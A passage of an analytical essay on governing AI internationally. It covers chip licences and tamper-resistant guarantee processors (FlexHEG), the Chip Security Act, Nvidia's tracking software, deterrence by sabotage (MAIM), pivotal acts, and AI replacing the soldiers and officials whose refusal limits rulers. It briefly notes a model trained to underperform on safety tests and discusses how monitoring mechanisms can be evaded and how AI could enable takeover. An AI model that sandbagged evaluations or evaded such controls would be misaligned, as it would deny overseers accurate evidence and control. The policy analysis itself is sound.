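Licences would greatly strengthen conditional supply, because a buyer who broke the rules could lose the use of its existing chips as well as future shipments. Suppose a government owns chips worth 100 to it and expects further deliveries worth 10. Licences would raise the amount it risks by breaking the rules from 10 to 110, and the coalition would not have to find or seize anything.

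A licence can last too long to stop a breach. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a compulsory firmware update every three months, but the operator of a data centre the size of Huawei's Horinger site could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations well before such a licence expired. Rajaraman and colleagues tie much shorter licences, which they call leases, to each successful location check. A short lease stops a breach sooner, but it also lets a network failure or a mistake by the issuer quickly stop lawful work.

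A valid licence shows only that the issuer gave permission, so someone still has to gather evidence on whether the holder deserves to have it renewed. Expiring licences for AI chips were still a proposal at the end of 2026, and the leases had only been described and simulated. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt large training runs worldwide, include offline licensing in their plan but accept that some mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready to use.

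### A chip that can enforce many rules

Each of these mechanisms enforces one kind of rule, and nobody knows which rules governments will want in ten years. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which would put a small second computer, called a "guarantee processor", beside each AI chip. It would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. It could sign statements about the chip's work and, if the people in charge of it wanted, block work that broke a rule.

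A sealed enclosure would surround both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If someone tried to open it, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything that others would trust. Designers could also make the device destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The enclosure and the guarantee processor would work separately, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that different parties might design and make them.

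Because the processors could exchange signed messages, thousands of them could add up their totals and certify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without disclosing the exact number. They could also require a safety test during training and stop training if the model scored too high on a dangerous capability. If the devices resisted tampering well enough, the coalition might not need to track them, because the rules would apply wherever the chips went (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

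FlexHEG could also ease the buyer's fear of losing access after complying. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could place its model, in encrypted form, on devices in another state. That state could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. The developer would permanently give up the power to cut off the state's access, and the state would have less reason to build its own model or steal one.

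The devices can only certify what their designers know how to measure. A safety test is of little use if a developer has trained the model to do badly on it, and Petrie's team calls this a very difficult open problem. The team is confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible but expects early versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions an early prototype shown in November 2024 and about $4 million of funding that month. That is a small budget for a device that has to withstand attacks by national governments, and the full design was still a proposal at the end of 2026.

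### Checking customers and refusing requests

Data-centre operators and model developers can enforce some rules without new hardware. Customer checks are the most familiar method, and the November 2026 export rule already depends on them. Avellar and Grunewald describe services that search company records for hidden links between a buyer and a blacklisted firm, and they class these checks as established and moderately effective. The checks show who appears to own the customer at the time of sale, but they don't track what the customer does afterwards.

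A cloud company can also check whether what a customer rents fits the customer's stated business. A small advertising agency that suddenly wanted 50,000 H100s, for example, would have to explain why. Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of check as less effective, and it works only if the company is willing to question a profitable order.

Developers routinely train models to decline certain requests, and they run separate filters on what users ask and what the model answers. A developer can change these rules for every customer of a hosted model at once, as Anthropic did with its new filter for Fable 5. A stricter filter can also block more requests that are harmless.

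Such errors matter when forbidden requests are rare. If one request in a million is forbidden and a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, it will block about a thousand harmless requests for every forbidden one. A coalition might accept that to keep people from getting help with biological weapons, but probably not to enforce a minor rule.

When a model refuses a request, the user may still get the answer elsewhere. Refusals are also weak once the weights are public, because people who have the weights can change the model. Refusals can't stop a government with its own engineers from training a model, although they can deprive those engineers of a useful assistant.

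### What these mechanisms don't reach

The hardware mechanisms work only on chips that contain them. Some chips already in use could get location checks through a software update, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that the H100's firmware protection is secure enough for more demanding rules. Those chips might stay outside the system for as long as they last.

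How much this matters depends on the coalition's goal. If the world's stock of computing power grows as fast as sales of new chips have, today's chips will provide only about 6 per cent of the total in three years, so a coalition that wants to control most of the world's compute could wait. Waiting may not work for a coalition that wants to control who can train powerful models, because better algorithms could by then let a modest collection of old chips train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

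The target also has physical possession of the chips. A government can keep them in a guarded building and have skilled engineers study them for years without risking arrest. The makers of bank cards and games consoles have to keep out criminals and hobbyists, which is much easier.

Chips from Huawei, or any other supplier outside the coalition, would lack such a mechanism unless the supplier agreed to add one. Developers can also split a training run across several sites so that each stays below a limit. FlexHEG devices could add up the totals across sites, but only if every site used them.

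### The Chip Security Act

By December 2026, the United States was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that semiconductor and technology industry groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of whether they were feasible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

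The Senate then included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

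The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the department would also study further safeguards. The Act does not require a way to switch chips off remotely, so it would raise the chance of detecting a breach but leave punishment to officials.

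Nvidia at first let customers choose whether to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. At the time, PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compared the software's accuracy to that of guessing a computer's location from its internet address. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

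That is roughly 2 per cent of the AI chips that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program also runs on computers that the data-centre operator controls, so its evidence is less reliable when the operator is dishonest.

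Nvidia made the announcement days before Congress questioned its chief executive about smuggling, so political pressure is the obvious explanation. Nvidia also had less to lose than in 2025, when it was still trying to sell chips in China. Eastland reports that by the time of the announcement, the company had told investors to expect no revenue from there.

### Why a buyer might refuse the chip

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Transformer suggests that a US bill, the Chip Security Act, had added to Chinese concerns, even though Congress had not passed it and it did not call for a kill switch.

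Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. The dispute does not prove that the H20 could be controlled remotely. Beijing had another reason to discourage purchases, since it wanted Chinese developers to buy Chinese chips. But it is very hard for a seller to prove that a complicated chip has no hidden function, and a public debate in Washington about adding one makes such suspicions more believable.

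The more effectively the coalition can stop a chip from breaking the rules, the more a buyer risks by owning one. Suppose a government values a shipment of American chips at 100 and the best alternative, with no remote control, at 70. It will choose the American chips if its expected loss from a shutdown is less than 30. If it would lose 150 in a shutdown, because ministries and hospitals had come to rely on the chips, it will buy them only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is below 20 per cent. If the alternative is worth 90, that chance has to be below about 7 per cent.

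Friendly governments would make the same calculation, and the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 gave them a recent example. They should worry less about location reports than about expiring licences, because only an expiring licence could stop a hospital's computers.

A coalition that only wants its rival to have less compute has little reason to mind when the rival refuses to buy its chips, especially while Huawei's output remains so small. But a coalition that wants to govern how others use AI needs them to own the chips that carry its rules. Each buyer who turns to another supplier escapes those rules and gives that supplier revenue it can use to make better chips.

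### Sharing control of the mechanism

Advocates of FlexHEG reply that buyers would have less to fear from a mechanism they could inspect and no single country controlled. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, and would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states set the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the technology's most distinctive advantages in agreements between states.

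An open design would largely answer China's complaint about hidden functions in the H20. Buyers would also need to know that the chip they received matched the published design. That would require monitoring the factories that make the processors and enclosures, in a way that satisfies countries that distrust each other. Nvidia has published the program that Fleet Intelligence installs, so customers can see what it collects, but Nvidia alone runs the service that verifies the results.

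Joint control deals with a different fear, that one government will abuse a power everyone knows it has. How well it works depends on the voting rule. Suppose five states jointly issue licences, and each renewal needs four signatures. Any two states can then cut off a buyer by refusing to sign. If a renewal needs only two signatures, four states have to refuse, so a buyer keeps its licence as long as two states reliably sign for it, even if it breaks the rules.

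The coalition therefore has to give up some of its enforcement power to get more buyers to accept the mechanism. That could be a good trade if most states already want the rule, such as one keeping powerful models away from terrorists. It is much less attractive to a small group that wants to impose a rule on everyone else, because the states whose signatures would reassure buyers are the ones most likely to block the rule.

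### What remains for inspectors

Technical checks can save inspectors a lot of work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running location checks continuously, inspecting by video occasionally, and visiting sites only for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. They think the US Bureau of Industry and Security could not visit every data centre, because it would remain short of resources even with the $450 million requested for 2027.

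The checks can also make inspections more reliable. American prosecutors allege that defendants in the Super Micro smuggling case deceived inspectors about which servers were on site. An inspector who obtains a signed reply from a running chip has better evidence than one who reads its label. Avellar and Grunewald also propose a low-tech check, asking the owner to send a randomly chosen chip to the nearest American embassy within a day or two. An owner who had moved the chips to another country would struggle to do that in time.

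But someone has to investigate when a chip stops replying, and to look for undeclared data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. A coalition that monitored only registered chips could miss undeclared data centres in the same way, so it would also need customs records, intelligence and access to suspicious buildings. With FlexHEG, it would need inspectors at the chip factories as well.

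Sanctions remain necessary for similar reasons. Technical enforcement could handle most ordinary breaches by companies that want to keep their chips working, so the coalition would need to threaten companies less often. But software cannot enforce the rules against a government that disables the mechanism or refuses to let anyone investigate a data centre that has stopped reporting. The coalition would then have to withhold the next shipment of chips or penalise the government in some other way, and the government would have to believe that the coalition would act.

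## Turning an AI lead into power over other states

If a government disables the controls on its chips and puts up with the sanctions, the coalition has to give up or use force. In 2026, nobody had a large enough lead in AI to compel a nuclear-armed state. Some people expect a lead to grow into a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to overcome all opposition. A coalition with that advantage could impose rules even on states that didn't need its chips or models.

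### How a lead could become decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the reasoning, although they reject the race that others use it to justify. AI that matched the best people at all cognitive work would automate most labour and speed up technological progress, and economic and technological superiority would then become military superiority. The argument needs four premises:

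1. AI speeds up AI research, so whoever has the best AI improves it fastest.
2. The leader's advantage grows faster than rivals can copy, steal or reinvent what it has.
3. The leader can turn better AI into military, cyber or economic superiority over other states.
4. Rivals can't stop the leader before it does so.

The conclusion fails if any of these is false. For example, a leader might build far better AI than anyone else but have the weights stolen before the AI had designed any weapons.

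### Research that speeds itself up

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. They don't claim that this would make progress a million times faster, since experiments take time to run, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

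By October 2026, AI had taken over part of this work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of such a feedback loop have arguably begun, because coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. This is still far from recursive self-improvement, because the work people still do limits the speedup. Suppose agents do 80 per cent of a project's work ten times faster, and people do the rest at the old speed. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only 5 times faster. The evidence supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research, but not yet that it does so by the large factor the argument needs.

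Faster progress would make a lead more valuable even if rivals stayed the same number of months behind. In the earlier illustration, better algorithms made compute 3 times as effective each year and the amount of compute grew 2.5-fold, so a four-month lead was worth about a factor of 2 in effective compute. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, effective compute would grow by a factor of 3¹⁰ × 2.5, or about 148,000, in a year. A four-month lead would then be worth a factor of about 53. Nobody knows whether there are that many improvements left to find, or whether researchers could test them quickly enough on the chips they have.

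Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such a gap would open. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and they think it could very likely steal a leading model if it wanted to. The open-weight lag of about four months in 2026 also doesn't suggest that a leader is pulling away. But that figure compares released models, and a company whose research suddenly accelerated might not release its best one.

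### From better AI to military superiority

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without threatening their nuclear weapons, perhaps by using a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat their nuclear weapons, by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile.

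A lead of a few months has most visibly become an advantage in cyberattack, as the July 2026 tests of Kimi K3 showed. But those tests used a browser and a simulated company network. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* notes that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks entirely. Defenders can also use the best models to find and repair weaknesses, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5.

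An attack on a nuclear arsenal has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one. On average six survive, and if the failures are independent, the chance that none survives is about 1 in 400. To have a 90 per cent chance of disabling them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98 per cent on each. Missile defences might stop a few survivors, but the attacker could not test the whole plan in advance.

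Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. They add that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quicker to launch in a crisis.

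A lead might therefore give a coalition power over weak states long before it gave power over strong ones. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and subnuclear dominance could be enough to coerce many of the others, at least those without a nuclear-armed ally. The coalition might still be unable to stop China or Russia from training a forbidden model.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output.

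When all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their shares of world output stay the same. Davidson's argument is that AI and robots would let a country turn output directly into more labour, which produces more output, so growth would keep accelerating. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

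Suppose a trading bloc produces 60 units a year, everyone else produces 40, and the two sides neither trade nor copy each other's technology. With k = 0.001, the bloc initially grows at 6 per cent a year and the others at 4 per cent.

| Year | Bloc's output | Everyone else's output | Bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

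Two months later the bloc's output becomes infinite in the equation, so the equation can apply only before growth runs into physical limits. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

If the countries outside the bloc trade freely with one another, they grow as one economy, so the bloc has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson thinks the United States could also pass half alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25 per cent share can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 25:75 to 200:75, a share of about 73 per cent, close to Davidson's figure of 70.

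No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson replies that even if everyone's output fell by two-thirds, the leader would still produce most of the world's output and could recover quickly.

Davidson is much less sure that the leader could stop other countries from copying its technology. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, and American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling AI labour to businesses there. For instance, an American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects preventing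 that spread to be easier, because once AI systems do all the research there will be no human researchers to leak secrets or spy.

This plan conflicts with governing by conditional supply, because the coalition would have to withhold its chips and models from the countries it wanted to influence. Growth also takes time, which rivals could use to prepare a military response. Davidson deliberately leaves that possibility out of his analysis.

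A single company would have even less time. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He originally expected a doubling time of about a year, though he later found faster growth more plausible.

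### A project that becomes a government

Forethought's note on world government describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence could end up ruling the world without planning to. The developers have to decide whose instructions the AI will follow when its written principles are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board then controls that AI and, by default, every later system the AI helps to build. If those systems quickly became far more capable than anything outside the project, the board could disarm other armies, stop rival projects and claim the resources of space. Nobody could force the board to give up this power, though it might choose to.

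Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how far the project can get without outsiders. If the project needed a new generation of chips, relying on outsiders would be a serious weakness, because companies in several countries would have to supply them. This would matter less if the project needed only better software, since it could use the chips it already had.

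Outsiders who expected such a government would have reason to steal the weights or bomb the data centres. Forethought therefore recommends promising them large benefits and respect for their sovereignty. It also recommends running the project under temporary rules that its members would later renegotiate, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. But the promises would be hardest to believe when outsiders most needed them to be kept. Delaney argues that once the United States had a decisive advantage, no outside pressure could enforce its assurances to China.

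### Using the lead once

Stopping a few dangerous projects should take less power than governing the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute now called MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that somebody would have to use a powerful AI to perform a "pivotal act", a large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI, which he meant as an indication of how powerful the AI would have to be, not as the actual plan. He also argued that any AI able to perform a pivotal act would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

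The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that even planning such an act does harm. The essay was written shortly before *AGI Ruin* and discusses the same idea. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith. As it grows, its employees will start to distrust colleagues who seem less committed to the plan. If it does obtain a powerful AI, its leaders will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop them, and will be more likely to decide rashly. Critch is not against shutting down dangerous projects, but he thinks it matters who does it.

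Yudkowsky's case is strongest if governments would otherwise act too late. Even then, a single act such as burning every GPU might not be enough, because it would leave the chip factories and the engineers who know how to use them. The group would have to destroy the factories too or watch them for years, and it would then be running a governance regime. In a 2023 essay in TIME, Yudkowsky proposed that governments do the enforcing instead. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes his view that the members of an international moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

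### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals who think an AI project will be used to subjugate them have a reason to attack it first. Hendrycks and colleagues base their theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this incentive. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival bidding for dominance sabotages the rival's AI project before it succeeds. It might start with spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power systems. As a last resort, it might bomb the site or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading states are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and nobody can reliably defend them against missiles. Building them underground would take three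 to five times as long.

To keep the standoff stable, they propose that states tell one another what would provoke sabotage, place data centres far from cities, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their projects. States should also keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, whom threats might not deter. If the United States and China accepted all this, they would in effect be enforcing a ban on fully automated AI research, both against each other and against anyone weaker.

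MIRI lists several requirements for deterrence, including a credible threat and a penalty larger than the gain. The deterring state also needs a red line that its rival can't get around, and it must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. Most of the criticism is about whether the deterring state would notice a breach, whether sabotage would work, and whether anyone would dare to try it.

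The automation of AI research is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch because it happens gradually. Wildeford and Delaney expect a leader to advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that thousands of AIs doing research without human direction would be a clear enough line, and that getting from there to superintelligence would probably take months or years. They add that vague lines can deter too, since nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a rival might need spies inside an AI company to learn whether AIs were doing its research without human direction.

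MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can replace a corrupted model with a saved copy, and even the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

The threat of delay may not deter a state from pursuing an AI project. Suppose the project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage would stop it 80 per cent of the time, its expected value is still 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage would have to work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter the state, or more than 99 per cent if success were worth 1,000. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a similar objection,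 that a state which gives up its project because of the threat loses the same thing it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well try.

The deterring state could also threaten wider hostilities as punishment. If a sabotaged project also brought losses of 50 from those hostilities, the project in the first example would be worth 20 − 10 − 40 = −30, and the state running it would give it up. But this threat brings back the danger of a major war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even when it doesn't deter, because it slows the leader down, makes it spend money on defences and gives everyone time to negotiate. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but in making it they concede that a determined leader might carry on.

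The threat may also be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments recognise the danger, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and there is more historical precedent for sabotaging weaker states than equals. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

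Some of these criticisms judge MAIM by the wrong standard, as Hendrycks and Khoja say. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project in advance, so the saboteur doesn't need forces that could survive an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why waiting could be dangerous. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

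(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the strike. With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize has to exceed about 12 if π is 0.9, but 910 if π is 0.1. Secure nuclear forces keep π low, which makes it safe to wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser can't retaliate, so waiting offers no such safety. That result assumes that the winner dominates completely, which is the claim Fearon disputes.

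Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it hold. He estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. The remaining 75 per cent includes cases where China keeps up, where sabotage leads to war, and where superintelligence can't overcome nuclear weapons, so it is not the chance that the United States would rule the world.

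RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making an AI lead less valuable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who builds advanced AI first. A state that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to race that rival or bomb its data centres.

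### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This monopoly is the closest precedent for a decisive technological lead, and the United States tried to use it to set worldwide rules.

On 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under it, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, beginning with the raw materials, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, and no Security Council member could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

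Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and the veto would remain. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. It would also have had to trust an authority in which America's friends were likely to have a majority. At the end of December, the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent it had no effect.

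The United States could have threatened war to make Stalin accept. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, was among those who suggested threatening or even waging war while only the United States had atomic bombs. But the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948. None was assembled, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. In May 1949 a military committee led by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe in a war.

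Stalin tested American resolve in June 1948 by blocking the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the first atomic bombs, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. American and British crews supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American nuclear monopoly didn't prevent the blockade. It may have helped deter Soviet forces from shooting down the supply planes, but Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war.

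Stalin could safely defy the United States over issues that mattered less than a world war, because he didn't believe the Americans would start one over them. American bombers could have devastated Moscow, but they couldn't have inspected Soviet mines and laboratories. In 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, a close copy of an American design that spies had helped them obtain.

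### How AI differs from the bomb

A lead in AI might be easier to use than the nuclear monopoly was. Using an atomic bomb against the Soviet programme would have meant starting a war, whereas an AI-assisted cyberattack could disable one laboratory without harming the surrounding city, so a threat to launch one would be easier to believe. AI could also help find hidden projects by searching intercepted messages and satellite images, which bombs couldn't do. The case for a decisive lead also depends on AI helping to improve AI, an advantage with no equivalent in nuclear weapons. Soviet engineers caught up in four years, but if AI research accelerated, a follower could be much further behind after the same period.

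Other differences favour the followers. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it as soon as they had a large data centre, whereas those who stole the American bomb design still needed years to produce plutonium. The United States also didn't have to sell its bombs, while AI companies depend on selling access to their models.

The most important difference from the American nuclear monopoly may be that the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1946, whereas the states an AI leader would most want to restrain already have them. After Hiroshima, everyone also knew what the bomb could do. A leader that believed its AI could disable a rival's arsenal would find it hard to prove this without attacking or revealing a method the rival could then block. The rival might not believe the claim and might refuse to obey, and the leader would then have to choose between backing down and risking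 nuclear war by attacking.

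## Replacing the people who enforce rules

Every government so far has needed people to carry out its orders, and those people have sometimes refused. If AI could do their work, a small group could enforce rules in its own country that any army or civil service would have refused to enforce.

### Why rulers need cooperation

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since the governed always have more force. He concluded that government rests on opinion, meaning people's beliefs about the public interest and about who has a right to power and property. An emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Even a tyrant who rules by fear depends on opinion, because one man can do little with his own strength, and people who fear him fear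 what others will do on his behalf.

In the 1550s, Étienne de la Boétie described in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* how the people a tyrant relies on are organised. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand profit under the six hundred, until millions have some stake in the tyranny. He thought this chain protected a tyrant better than guards did, since Roman emperors' own archers killed more of them than their guards saved.

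*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) uses a mathematical model called selectorate theory. The selectorate is the S people who have a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the W members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. To keep their support, the leader has to give them at least as much as they would expect to get by defecting to a rival.

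A rival can offer them a great deal today but can't credibly promise to keep them, because once in power he will pick his own favourites. Each member of the selectorate then has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. In a simplified version, leaders offer only private rewards and supporters value these in proportion to their size. The leader then has to spend this share of revenue on supporters:

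(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S),

where δ is the value of a reward next year compared with the same reward now. If δ is 0.9, a leader who needs 900 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000 has to spend about 53 per cent of revenue on them. One who needs only 100 spends 11 per cent. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, add that for a coalition of a given size, leaders spend less on loyalty the longer they have been in power.

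The formula gives all supporters equal weight, although losing a tank commander is usually more dangerous for a ruler than losing a fisheries minister. But AI enforcers would clearly reduce W, so the remaining supporters could demand less, and if W fell to zero, the ruler would have no supporters to bargain with.

AI could also make a ruler less dependent on taxpayers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with income that needs little labour from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, tend to become more authoritarian when threatened with revolution. Governments without such income tend to provide more public goods and democratise instead. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme case in which AI and robots mean that elites and everyone else no longer need each other, and elites lose their reason to pay for things like public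 education.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

In February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines lost power 18 days after an election he claimed to have won. Two days after the vote, about thirty computer operators working on the official count walked out, saying the published totals didn't match their figures. The legislature, which Marcos's party controlled, declared him the winner anyway.

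On 22 February, the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy head of the armed forces, Fidel Ramos, withdrew their support and took refuge in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers. The city's Catholic archbishop asked people over the radio to protect them, and huge crowds filled the avenue between the camps. Marines were sent in armoured vehicles but stopped when civilians blocked the road. Helicopter crews sent against the rebels landed in their camp and joined them. A marine commander whose guns were in range of the camp was repeatedly ordered to fire but kept finding reasons to delay. Marcos fled on 25 February.

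The loss of support from the United States, his main foreign backer, also contributed to Marcos's fall, as did his televised order to his chief of staff not to attack. But he began with far more soldiers than the rebels and lost control of most of them within days, with very little fighting.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. But soldiers also abandon rulers who already seem to be losing, so some of these defections were probably a result of a campaign's success rather than a cause of it.

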